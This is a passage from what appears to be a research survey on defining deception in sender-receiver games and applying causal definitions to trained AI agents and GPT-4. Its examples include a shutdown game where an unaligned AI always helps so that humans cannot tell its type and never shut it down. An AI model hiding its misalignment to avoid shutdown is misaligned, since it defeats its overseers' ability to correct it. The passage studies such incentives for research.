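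Zhang and Emu found a similar gap between a message's immediate and final effects. They measured how much a message changed the model's probabilities for the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer. On MATH-500, messages improved accuracy even in runs where those probabilities barely changed. On other tasks, large changes in the probabilities didn't reliably lead to better answers.

### Listening without obeying

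Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, criticises CIC for measuring whether a receiver follows orders. The measure doesn't account for a receiver's ability to assess a message and reject or reinterpret it. Because CIC holds the receiver's observation fixed in each game, it can detect a receiver that follows messages in some situations and not in others. But a CIC of zero can't distinguish a receiver that doesn't read the message from one that reads it and decides not to act on it.

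This distinction matters for deception. When the sender in the running example uses m1 in three-quarters of Bad rounds, a calibrated receiver rejects after either message. Its CIC is therefore zero, although m1 in Bad still misleads it. Varying the payoffs, as in the previous section, can show whether a receiver uses the messages. Suppose accepting earned 1 in Good and lost 0.6 in Bad, while rejecting earned nothing. The receiver should then accept when its probability of Good is above 0.375. A receiver that used the messages would accept after m1, when that probability is 0.4, and reject after m2, while one that ignored them would still reject after both.

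## When a misleading message counts as deceptive: benefit, stability and shared gain

A sender that observes the state imperfectly can mislead its receiver, and so can a half-trained network that still emits symbols almost at random, but few people would call either deceptive. Philosophers traditionally exclude such accidents by requiring an intention to cause a false belief, a requirement the next section discusses. Biologists who study fireflies can't use that requirement, so many of them ask whether the sender benefits. Fallis and Lewis explain why benefit can replace intention. If a sender gains from a misleading message, selection or learning tends to reinforce it, so the receiver's mistake is no longer an accident.

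Some researchers apply the same idea to language models. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adapts a definition from animal signalling, partly because intent is hard to ascribe to AI systems. It treats an untrue signal as an error if the signal brings the system no benefit. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by whether a system's signals produce false beliefs and then actions that benefit the system. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which the deceiver need only "typically" benefit. To apply any of these definitions, an experimenter has to decide what to compare the sender's payoff with.

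### Skyrms's test and a counterexample

Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what it would have earned if the receiver had known the state. In the running example, the sender earns 1 by sending m1 in Bad, but would earn 0 if the receiver knew the state, because the receiver would reject. Skyrms also requires the receiver to earn less than it would have if it had known the state, and here it earns 0 instead of 1. The message is misleading and the sender uses it regularly, so it is deceptive by Skyrms's definition.

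Fallis and Lewis argue that a message can pass this test and still be an accident. Their counterexample, Game 2, has two equally likely states and three acts. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| State 2 | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

The sender has three messages, here called X, Y and Z. In state 1 it sends X three-quarters of the time and Z one-quarter of the time. In state 2 it sends X and Y each three-eighths of the time, and Z one-quarter of the time. After X, state 1 has a probability of 2/3, so the receiver does best with act 1. The sender uses Y only in state 2, so the receiver responds with act 2. Z is equally common in both states, so each state's probability stays at one half and the receiver chooses act 3, the safe choice.

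In state 2, X misleads the receiver, because the probability of the true state falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It also passes Skyrms's test. The sender earns 4 instead of the 0 it would get from an informed receiver, and the receiver earns 0 instead of 10. But Z would have earned the sender 12 without misleading anyone. The sender's average payoff in state 2 is

3/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 0 + 1/4 × 12 = 4.5

Fallis and Lewis use the replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection. In this model, a message becomes more common in a state if it earns more than the average there and less common if it earns less. X earns 4, so selection removes it from state 2 as long as the receiver's responses stay the same.

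They also compare whole policies. This sender averages 8.25 per round. It would average 6 if it always revealed the state and 12 if it sent the same message every time, since the receiver would then always choose act 3. A sender that used to reveal everything would therefore have reason to adopt the policy with X, but one that used to reveal nothing would not. Skyrms's test compares the sender only with full disclosure, so it doesn't distinguish these two cases.

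The prediction that X will disappear assumes that the receiver doesn't adapt. As Z becomes more common in state 2, it becomes evidence for that state, and once its share in state 2 passes three-eighths, the receiver's best response to Z is act 2. Z then gives the sender no payoff. By that time the share of X in state 2 has dropped only from 37.5% to about 35%, and it starts to rise because X is now the only message that gives the sender a payoff. If the receiver keeps making its best response, the sender eventually uses X in both states, and X no longer misleads because it carries no information. Fallis and Lewis are right that selection acts against X at the start, but X would pass a test based on selection a little later in the same run.

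### What keeps a misleading message in use

Fallis and Lewis still require that the sender benefit, but they tie that benefit to whatever explains why the message persists, which could be an equilibrium or a learning process that makes the message more frequent. They give an example of each.

The equilibrium comes from Skyrms's leading example, whose three states are equally likely.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
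|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In states 1 and 2, the sender wants act 3, while the receiver prefers to match its act to the state. Suppose the sender sends X in 7/9 of state 1 rounds and 2/9 of state 2 rounds, sends Y in the rest of those rounds, and always sends Z in state 3. After X, the probabilities of the three states are 7/9, 2/9 and 0. The receiver expects 7.8 from act 1 and 8 from act 3, so it chooses act 3, and it does the same after Y. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In state 2, X lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9, and Fallis and Lewis conclude that X is deceptive.

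This example is less convincing than it looks, because the sender earns 10 in every state but would earn the same by using a single message for states 1 and 2, which would mislead nobody. Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that the game has equilibria without misleading messages, but reply that many of its equilibria do have them. That makes a misleading code a likely result, but the sender still gains nothing by misleading.

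Their other example, Game 3, is not in equilibrium. It again has three equally likely states, but the sender has only two messages.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| State 2 | 5, 0 | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

At first the sender uses X for state 1 and Y for the other two states, and the receiver answers X with act 1 and Y with act 3. In state 2, X would earn the sender 5 and Y would earn 2, so selection favours X there. When the share of X in state 2 reaches two-sevenths, X gives the states the same misleading probabilities as before, (7/9, 2/9, 0), and earns 5 in state 2, where the sender's average is 2.9. Fallis and Lewis call this use of X deceptive, but it isn't deceptive by Skyrms's test, because the sender would earn 10 if the receiver knew the state.

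Skyrms's verdict has some appeal here, since the sender would rather be understood but lacks a third message. Learning also undoes the effect. By the log score, X stops misleading in state 2 once the sender uses it there more than half the time, and selection raises its use above that level. Fallis and Lewis don't claim to have a complete definition. They accept that a sender can benefit in several ways, and that nobody has yet given necessary and sufficient conditions for a misleading message to be non-accidental.

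### Testing a trained sender

The comparison with the average has a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning, called the advantage:

advantage of m in state s = sender's payoff after m in s − sender's average payoff in s

Under the replicator dynamics, a message's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the message's advantage. When a policy is a simple table, policy-gradient training also favours messages with a positive advantage on average. An experimenter can measure the advantage by replaying a round with each message the sender might have sent, as in the listening tests, and recording the sender's payoff instead of the receiver's.

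| Misleading message | It earns | Average in that state | Best other message earns | With an informed receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, m1 in Bad | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Game 2, X in state 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 12 | 0 |
| Skyrms's game, X in state 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Game 3, X in state 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 2 | 10 |

In the running example, m1 has an advantage of 3/4 in Bad, and the sender gains by every comparison in the table. If a sender always uses the same message in a state, that message alone determines the average, so its advantage is zero. Comparing it with the best other message is then more useful, because this shows whether the sender could do better by switching.

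If the sender's policy is a table, a positive advantage for a message in some state predicts that training will make the message more common there. The prediction is less reliable for a neural network, which uses the same weights for many states, so rewards in one state can make a message more common in another where it earns no reward. The experimenter can check the prediction by resuming training from a saved copy of both agents, several times with different random seeds, and tracking how often the sender uses the message in the state being tested. Game 2 shows why it is useful to do this both with the receiver frozen and with it still learning.

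A control run can show whether the sender's benefit causes the increase. Suppose the experimenter resumes training but gives the sender the same reward as the receiver. In Bad, the sender now gets 0 for m1 and 1 for m2, so the advantage of m1 falls from 3/4 to −3/4, and a sender that sees the state should stop sending it. If m1 stays just as common, something other than its payoff is sustaining it, such as the sender not seeing the state clearly.

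### Uses that would undermine the code

Godfrey-Smith bases his account of deception on the stability of the code instead of accuracy and benefit. He discusses a male vervet monkey that gives false alarm calls to keep a rival away. The call works because other monkeys use it when there is a predator. These uses maintain the code, but false alarms would undermine it if they became more common, and he calls uses that undermine the code deceptive. The running example fits this account because sending m1 in Good gives the receiver a reason to accept, while sending it in Bad more than half the time would remove that reason.

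Fallis and Lewis turn the idea into a test that increases a message's share in one state, keeps the rest of the sender's policy fixed, and checks whether the receiver's best response to that message ever changes. They use the mixed equilibrium in Skyrms's game to argue that undermining the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for deception. Sending X in state 2 misleads the receiver, but act 3 remains the best response to X even if the sender always sends it in that state. Sending Y in state 2 doesn't mislead, because it raises the probability of the truth from 1/3 to 7/9. Yet if Y's share in that state rises above 8/9, the receiver switches to act 2, as it would without any message.

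The case of Y depends on what "undermine" means. The receiver switches because Y has become strong evidence of state 2, not because it has lost trust in the message, and it earns more by switching. Godfrey-Smith could reply that a use undermines the code only if it makes the message less worth following, which would exclude Y. That reply wouldn't help with X, which he would have to accept as misleading but not deceptive.

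*Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez, 2015) presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. Fallis and Lewis dispute one of the examples, arguing that the receiver would abandon its original response if the sender always used the message in the state in question. For trained agents, the experimenter can settle such disputes case by case by forcing the sender to use the message more often and retraining the receiver. The result shows how often the sender can use the message misleadingly before the receiver changes its response, which is useful to know whether or not that limit defines deception.

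### Departures from common use

In *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016), Gregory McWhirter defines deception by reference to a population of senders. The receiver can't tell the senders apart, so it responds to their average policy. As Fallis and Lewis set out the definition, an individual sender misuses a message in a state if two conditions hold:

- The true state is more probable given the message from this sender than given the message from the population.
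- Some false state is less probable given the message from this sender than given the message from the population.

Misuse is deceptive if it also meets Skyrms's conditions on payoffs.

Suppose three-quarters of the senders in the running example are honest, sending m1 only in Good, while the rest send it in every state. On average, the population sends m1 in a quarter of Bad rounds, so a receiver that can't identify the sender assigns Good a probability of 2/3 after m1. If it knew that m1 came from a dishonest sender, it would assign Good only 1/3. The dishonest senders misuse m1 in Bad and benefit from doing so, so they are deceptive on McWhirter's definition.

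Suppose instead that every sender sends m1 in a quarter of Bad rounds. The receiver's beliefs, acts and payoffs are the same, but no sender departs from the average, so there is no misuse. Fallis and Lewis make the same point with the mixed equilibrium in Skyrms's game and conclude that misuse isn't necessary for deception. They also argue that it isn't sufficient. If a message, as the population uses it, moves the probabilities of the three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), a sender that never uses it in state 3 misuses it in state 1, even though it brings the receiver closer to the truth.

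In *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, McWhirter applies the definition to begging by chicks and bluffing by stomatopods, a group of crustaceans, and finds that it allows universal deception in equilibrium. The definition's main limitation for machine learning is that researchers often train a single sender, or give all senders the same network. The population is then uniform, so nothing in it can count as misuse. One could adapt the definition by treating a sender's earlier policies as the population. If a receiver was frozen after learning its beliefs from a sender that used m1 in a quarter of Bad rounds, the same sender would be misusing m1 once it sent it in every Bad round.

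### Whether the receiver has to lose

Skyrms's definition includes a loss to the receiver, though he doubts that much depends on it. Fallis and Lewis leave it out for two reasons. First, people tell white lies to spare others embarrassment, which looks like deception for the receiver's own good. Second, the benefit requirement is meant to explain why the sender keeps sending the message, and the receiver's loss doesn't help explain that.

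In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) also drop the requirement that the sender benefit. They point out that human lies come in every combination of gain and loss, including lies that hurt the liar and help the listener. For animals, they rely on imagined cases. In one, a few members of a group can detect an elusive predator and warn the others with an existing call for a different predator. The others flee in a way suited to the wrong predator, which is still better than staying put, while the caller attracts the elusive predator's attention. Artiga and Paternotte admit that they have found no real animal case like this. Fallis and Lewis reply that such a call can spread only if it helps the caller's relatives. The caller's genes then benefit, which Fallis and Lewis count as a benefit to the sender.

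Artiga and Paternotte replace the benefit condition with a requirement that the message has the function of misinforming and succeeds in doing so. They define a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. For a trained sender, the equivalent question is whether training reinforced the message because it misled the receiver.

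A misleading message can benefit its sender even when its function isn't to mislead, because the sender may be rewarded just for sending it. For example, a sender that earns a bonus for emitting m1, whatever the receiver does, will send m1 in Bad and mislead the receiver, but the receiver's mistake contributes nothing to the bonus. An experimenter can check for this by blocking the message before it reaches the receiver. In the running example, blocking the message lowers the sender's payoff in those rounds from 1 to 0, whereas a sender with a bonus for emitting m1 would still receive it. Bonuses of this kind can't arise with cheap talk, but they can when the signals are physical actions, as in the game Rescue the General.

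The receiver's losses are still worth measuring, because they determine how long it will go on listening.

### Fireflies after their prey adapt

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, to attract its males and eat them. Skyrms considers this a clear case of deception. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives a simplified numerical version. A male approaching a new area will find a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, or nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so he learns to treat a flash as proof of a mate. When the first predator flashes, the probability he assigns to a predator falls from 1/6 to 0 and the predator gets a meal, so the flash counts as deceptive when judged by either accuracy or benefit.

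Later all the predators flash and the males adapt. A flash now means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, the probability of the true state doubles, and the male's beliefs improve by both the log score and the Brier score. Fallis and Lewis therefore conclude that the signal is no longer deceptive. The flash only rules out the empty area and leaves the odds between mate and predator unchanged. They call the predator sneaky because it fails to reveal the whole truth.

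For Godfrey-Smith, the predator's flash is still deceptive, because males would stop responding if too many flashes came from predators. Skyrms and Barrett's approach, which defines a signal's meaning by its use where interests coincide, also counts the flash as deceptive. Both sexes gain when a male finds a mate, so the flash means "mate" and is false when a predator sends it.

A predator's flash can mislead even an adapted male. If a share r of predators flash, an adapted male gives a predator the probability r/(2 + r) after a flash. This is below the prior of 1/6 when r is below 0.4, so by the log score a predator's flash misleads him until two in five predators use it. By the Brier score, the threshold is about three in four. Each flashing predator does the same thing and gets the same meal on either side of the threshold, which may be why Fallis and Lewis's verdict seems strange.

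The verdict also depends on how one divides up the states. Suppose we group predators and empty areas together as "no mate". A flash then lowers the probability of no mate from 2/3 to 1/3. When a predator flashes, the male therefore loses 1 bit, because the probability of the true state halves, whereas with three states it doubled and he gained 1 bit. The two-state numbers are those of the running example, with Good for a mate, Bad for no mate and m1 for a flash, since a quarter of the cases with no mate involve a predator.

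An experimenter should therefore choose the states before calculating any scores, and the receiver's payoffs are a reasonable guide. If each act gives the receiver the same payoff in two situations, the receiver has no reason to tell them apart. In the running example, accepting is equally bad in every Bad round, so two states are enough, and m1 keeps misleading an adapted receiver as long as it is more common in Good than in Bad. A male firefly wastes a trip if he flies to an empty area but loses his life if he flies to a predator, so there is good reason to separate those states. It also helps to report the change in the probability of a mate, because that is what makes the male approach.

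### Deception inside a cooperative channel

All of these accounts judge one message at a time. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez instead treats the whole channel as a joint project of sender and receiver and judges it by how well it serves them both. He considers every possible channel in Skyrms's game, including those the agents would not reach by themselves. He rescales each agent's payoffs into a distortion, which is 0 for the best payoff in the game and 1 for the worst, and looks for channels where neither agent can do better without the other doing worse.

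These channels lie on a line between two extremes. At one end, the sender uses one message for states 1 and 2, and the receiver answers with act 3. The sender then averages 10 and the receiver 8.67. At the other end, the receiver always gets its preferred act, and the sender averages 4.67 and the receiver 10. Both ends are equilibria. Martínez treats the midpoint as a candidate for a fair compromise and gives a channel that produces it. The table shows how often the receiver performs each act in each state.

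| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| State 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All states | | | | 7.33 | 9.33 |

Martínez writes that both agents get the same out of this channel. Each agent's payoff is exactly halfway between its worst and best averages on the line, although the two payoffs are not equal.

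The simplest way to produce the channel is to use one message for each act. The message for act 3 then gives the receiver probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0) for the three states. In state 2, this lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 0.3 and makes the receiver's beliefs less accurate by the log and Brier scores. The sender earns 10 instead of the 2 it would earn if the receiver were informed, and the receiver earns 8 instead of 10. By Skyrms's test, this message is deceptive. Martínez says the same of the message for act 2, but that message always leads to the act an informed receiver would choose, so the sender gains nothing by Skyrms's comparison.

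Fallis and Lewis's remedy doesn't remove the problem. In state 2, the message for act 3 earns 10, compared with an average of 4.4, so learning would make it more frequent. Martínez finds it awkward to say that the sender is manipulating the receiver through a channel designed to be fair to both. He adds that receivers have power too, since they can withhold acts the sender wants. If the sender manipulates the receiver at the equilibrium that suits the sender best, by the same reasoning the receiver manipulates the sender at the other equilibrium.

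But the same compromise is possible without a misleading message. Suppose the receiver performs act 3 half the time in state 1 and half the time in state 2, and otherwise does what suits it best. The averages are again 7.33 and 9.33. The message for act 3 now gives the receiver probabilities of (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the three states, which makes its beliefs more accurate in both state 1 and state 2. The message is still deceptive by Skyrms's test, because it raises the probability of a false state. Martínez's argument is therefore strong against Skyrms's test, but weaker against a definition under which a deceptive message must make the receiver's beliefs less accurate.

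His midpoint is also unstable. In states 1 and 2, the sender earns more from the message for act 3 than from the alternatives, so ordinary training would move the sender towards the end of the line it prefers. Martínez notes that no equilibrium reaches the fairer compromises. A designer could impose such a compromise, but separately trained agents would need a way to commit to it.

*Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that agents with different interests will be strategic about what they reveal, but argues that signals optimised to reflect the world still differ from signals optimised to control someone's decisions. Its example is an imagined health agency that advises the public against buying masks in order to save them for doctors. An analysis of only the channel from states to acts would describe the agency as choosing signals that bring about the acts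 it wants, and would leave out the idea that it misinformed anyone.

### The same tension in the running example

The running example combines a misleading message with a policy that benefits both agents.

| | Sender's average | Receiver's average | Rounds in which a message misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Current policy | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Full disclosure | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

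The sender's average is also the rate of acceptance. Compared with full disclosure, the receiver loses 1/6 per round and the sender gains 1/6, but both do better than under silence. Whether the policy as a whole hurts the receiver therefore depends on the baseline. But sending m1 in Bad leaves the receiver worse off by 1 compared with either silence or disclosure.

The policy resembles Martínez's midpoint. If the sender used m1 in half of Bad rounds, the receiver would average 2/3 and gain nothing from listening. The sender currently uses it in a quarter of them, so both agents' average payoffs are halfway between that point and full disclosure.

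In this game, however, any other code that gave the sender the same gain would also mislead a calibrated receiver. The sender can beat full disclosure only if the receiver sometimes accepts when the state is Bad. The receiver accepts only after a message that makes Good at least as likely as Bad, and any such message lowers the probability of Bad from 2/3 to 1/2 or less. The sender's entire gain over full disclosure therefore comes from rounds in which the state is Bad and the message has made the receiver think Bad is less likely.

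## Causal definitions of deception and their use on trained policies

Belief scores and measures of benefit both compare what happened with what would have happened under an alternative, such as silence or an honest report. Causal models make these comparisons explicit. The experimenter draws a diagram of the game, changes one part of it, and works out what the agents would then do. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, used this method to define an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs or intentions. In 2023 they added beliefs and intentions, both defined through behaviour.

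### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram represents a game as nodes joined by arrows. In the running example, the state is a chance node, because nature sets it. The message and the receiver's action are decision nodes, which have no probabilities until the agents choose their policies. Each agent has a utility node for its payoff. The receiver's utility node has arrows from the state and the action, because the receiver's payoff depends on both, while the sender's has an arrow only from the action.

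An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent observes when it decides. One link runs from the state to the message and another from the message to the action. No link runs from the state to the action because the receiver does not observe the state.

In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) interpret such diagrams causally, so that one can ask what would happen if something outside the game changed a node. The answer depends on whether the agents can adapt. For example, if an experimenter forces the sender to send m1 in every round, a frozen receiver will always accept, while one that retrains will always reject. Hammond and colleagues call the change "post-policy" if the agents have already fixed their policies and "pre-policy" if they can still adjust them.

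### An incentive to deceive

The 2022 definition applies to a game in equilibrium and has three steps.

1. **Influence.** The sender has an incentive to influence the receiver's decision if some other policy would earn the sender less against the receiver's current policy, and the receiver would decide differently if it responded optimally to that other policy.
2. **Signalling.** The sender has an incentive to signal a variable if it has an incentive to influence the decision, but would have none in a modified game where the receiver observes the variable. The influence must then depend on the receiver's ignorance of that variable.
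3. **Deception.** The sender has an incentive to deceive the receiver about the variable if it has an incentive to signal it, and the receiver would decide differently if it observed the variable while the sender kept its policy.

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a shutdown game. An AI is either aligned with human preferences or unaligned, with equal probability. It knows its type and chooses whether to help humans. A human sees this choice, but not the type, and decides whether to shut the AI down. The AI gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It also gains 1 for acting according to its type (helping if aligned, not helping if unaligned) and loses 1 otherwise. The human gains 1 for leaving an aligned AI on or shutting down an unaligned one, and loses 1 otherwise. Each cell gives the AI's payoff, then the human's.

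| AI's type | AI's action | Human leaves it on | Human shuts it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Helps | 11, 1 | −9, −1 |
| Aligned | Doesn't help | 9, 1 | −11, −1 |
| Unaligned | Helps | 9, −1 | −11, 1 |
| Unaligned | Doesn't help | 11, −1 | −9, 1 |

If the AI helped only when aligned, the human would shut down every AI that didn't help. An unaligned AI would then earn −9 by not helping and 9 by helping. In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues analyse, the AI helps whether or not it is aligned. The human would shut it down only if it didn't help, so the human never shuts it down. The AI earns 10 on average and the human earns 0.

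An AI that helped only when aligned would average 1 instead of 10, and the human's best response would be to shut it down in half of all games instead of never. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence the human. If the human could see the AI's type, the human would shut down every unaligned AI however it behaved, and the influence would disappear, so the AI also has an incentive to signal its type. A human who could see the type while the AI went on helping would shut it down in half of all games. The human never does so in equilibrium, so the AI has an incentive to deceive.

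### A disagreement with belief scores

If an AI always helps, whether or not it is aligned, its action reveals nothing about its type. The human assigns probability 1/2 to its being unaligned both before and after it helps, so the log and Brier scores don't change, and the mutual information between type and action is zero. Measured against the prior, helping never misleads the human, yet the AI has an incentive to deceive under the causal definition. Ward and colleagues accept this consequence and remark that an incentive to withhold information also counts as an incentive to signal.

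A belief score measures how far the AI's action moved the human's beliefs, while the causal definition compares the human's decision with the one an informed human would make. It attributes the difference to the AI because another policy would have changed the decision. This resembles the full-information baseline for beliefs, but also requires that the sender could have made a difference. Fallis and Lewis would say that the AI keeps the human in the dark. Still, this kind of concealment can be a deliberate goal of training. The survey *AI Deception* describes research on "dissimulation", in which agents choose actions that fit several possible goals so that an observer can't tell which one they have.

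Sobel's definition can agree with the causal one here because it compares helping with refusing, the other action the AI could have taken. If the human would think an AI that refused was more likely to be unaligned than aligned, an unaligned AI's help counts as deceptive. But this depends on what the human would conclude from a refusal, and the AI never refuses in equilibrium.

The disagreement also depends on the prior. If the AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, the human expects 0 from either leaving it on or shutting it down after it helps, so leaving it on is only just a best response. Suppose instead that the AI is aligned with probability 0.4. If both types always helped, the human would shut every AI down. In one equilibrium, aligned AIs always help, unaligned AIs help two-thirds of the time, and the human leaves a helpful AI on one time in ten. Helping lowers the probability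 that the AI is unaligned from 0.6 to 0.5, so when an unaligned AI helps, the human's belief score falls by 0.263 bits. The AI still has an incentive to deceive, and its behaviour is now also misleading by the belief score.

### How much the 2022 definition covers

Another example shows how broad the definition is. An AI has to describe where a diamond is, and a human has to say whether it is in the vault. The AI earns 1 for giving coordinates too precise for the human to understand and nothing for a plain statement. It always gives the coordinates, so the human learns nothing. Ward and colleagues conclude that the AI has an incentive to deceive, as a side effect of pursuing accuracy. But the AI's payoff doesn't depend on the human's answer, so it gains nothing from the human's ignorance. A definition that requires the sender to benefit from the receiver's mistake would exclude this case.

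In the other example, an AI decides whether a military commander receives an intelligence report about a possible nuclear attack. The AI hasn't read the report and wants to prevent a launch. If an attack is more likely than not, the commander would launch without the report, so the AI passes it on. If an attack is less likely, the commander would not launch without the report, so the AI withholds it. In the second case, the AI has an incentive to deceive the commander about a report whose contents it doesn't know. Ward and colleagues note that a definition based on honesty, meaning accurate signals about what the agent has observed, would exclude this case. They warn that an agent could satisfy such a definition by manipulating its own beliefs.

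They argue that a broad definition is useful for safety guarantees. With two agents and an incentive to signal, the sender has no incentive to deceive if and only if its policy is truthful, meaning that the receiver always acts as if it had observed the variable. They also prove that a truthful policy gives the receiver its best possible payoff if the sender affects that payoff only through the receiver's decision. However, the definition does not distinguish a sender that reveals too little from one that moves beliefs in the wrong direction.

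### Adding belief and intention

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They define belief and intention by how an agent would behave if the game were different, which avoids claims about the agent's inner life.

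Their main example is a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. The sender defends or retreats, and the receiver then decides whether to attack. The sender earns 2 if the receiver doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The receiver earns 1 for attacking a weak sender or not attacking a strong one, and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium they study, the sender always defends and the receiver attacks only if the sender retreats.

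**Belief.** An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. The receiver in the war game never attacks, as if it knew the sender was strong, but it would have attacked had it known the sender was weak. It therefore believes the sender is strong, and this belief is false when the sender is weak. Philosophers call acting this way "acceptance". Under this definition, an agent either believes a proposition or doesn't, so a receiver that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure may have the same belief. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a continuous measure could be more precise.

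**Intention.** An agent intends an effect if it would have chosen differently had the effect been guaranteed whatever it chose. In the war game, the alternative is an honest policy, which defends when strong and retreats when weak. The table gives the sender's average payoffs.

| Sender's policy | Receiver attacks only after a retreat | Receiver never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
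| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Given the receiver's actual policy, the sender does better by always defending. If the receiver never attacked, the honest policy would be better, because a weak sender could retreat safely. The sender therefore defends to prevent an attack.

The sender deceives the receiver about a proposition if the sender intends to bring about the receiver's decision, the receiver believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the sender does not believe it. In the war game, a weak sender meets all these conditions for the proposition that it is strong. It doesn't count as believing this, because it would defend even if it knew that it was weak.

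The requirement about the sender's belief excludes honest mistakes. Ward and colleagues give the example of a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time and makes a wrong call in good faith. The requirement also distinguishes the two senders in the running example, which both send m1 in a quarter of Bad rounds. The sender with the blurred view would send m2 if it knew the state was Bad, so it believes the state is Good when it sends m1 in a Bad round. The sender with the clear view knows the state is Bad and sends m1 anyway.

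Requiring intention excludes another type of accident. If a submarine honestly reports a minefield's location but noise in the channel corrupts the report, the receiver forms a false belief that the sender didn't intend.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that deception requires an agent to mislead while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. The 2023 definition is weaker, requiring only that the sender not believe the falsehood. A sender that always defends observes its type, but its equilibrium behaviour does not show that it represents the type.

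Belief scores also give a different result from this definition. The receiver assigns a probability of 0.9 to the sender being strong both before and after the sender defends, and would not attack even without a signal. So defending didn't create the false belief, though by always defending the sender prevents the receiver from learning the truth.

### A formal test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this idea of intention into an inequality. They compare an agent's policy with an alternative it could have followed, and fix a set of outcomes at the values they took under the actual policy. The agent intends these outcomes if

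average payoff of actual policy ≤ average payoff of alternative, with the outcomes fixed

and the inequality fails if any of the outcomes, or any of the situations in which they are fixed, is left out. This requirement that the set be minimal excludes side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Making the insurance payment certain would remove his reason to start the fire, but making the loss of the car certain would not. He therefore intended to collect the money, not to destroy the car.

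In the running example, the sender averages 1/2. An honest sender that used m1 only in Good would average 1/3 against the same receiver. If the receiver also accepted in the sixth of rounds where the actual sender sends m1 in Bad, the honest sender would average 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The inequality then holds, and removing any of these acceptances would make it fail, so by this definition the sender intends the receiver to accept in exactly those rounds.

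The formal definition uses the agent's causal model of the world, which an experimenter usually can't inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. The experimenter makes an outcome certain and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions are equivalent if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher payoff.

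Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player must collect a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When other researchers placed a coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not by itself a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, which they take as evidence that it intended to get the coin.

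They also tested the language model GPT-4. In one prompt, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told the user to seek emergency help and not to self-treat. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. On the behavioural definition, this change is evidence that the model intended the user to seek help.

A similar test gave a less plausible result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test shows that the model intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the added sentence made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the intervention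 did more than make it certain that the user would know how to make the explosive.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related problem about beliefs. When researchers change a prompt to alter what a language model believes, they cannot easily tell whether they have changed its belief or led it to play a role. The paper considers replacing claims about intentional states with purely behavioural evaluations, but notes that these would not strictly test for deception.

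### Detecting and preventing deception in two games

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turned the 2023 definition into a program and tested it on the war game and a betting game. In the betting game, the receiver bets on a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sender sees the number and sends 0, 1 or 2 as its message. The sender earns some reward if the receiver bets correctly, but in a tenth of rounds it earns more if the receiver bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Only the sender knows when these rounds occur.

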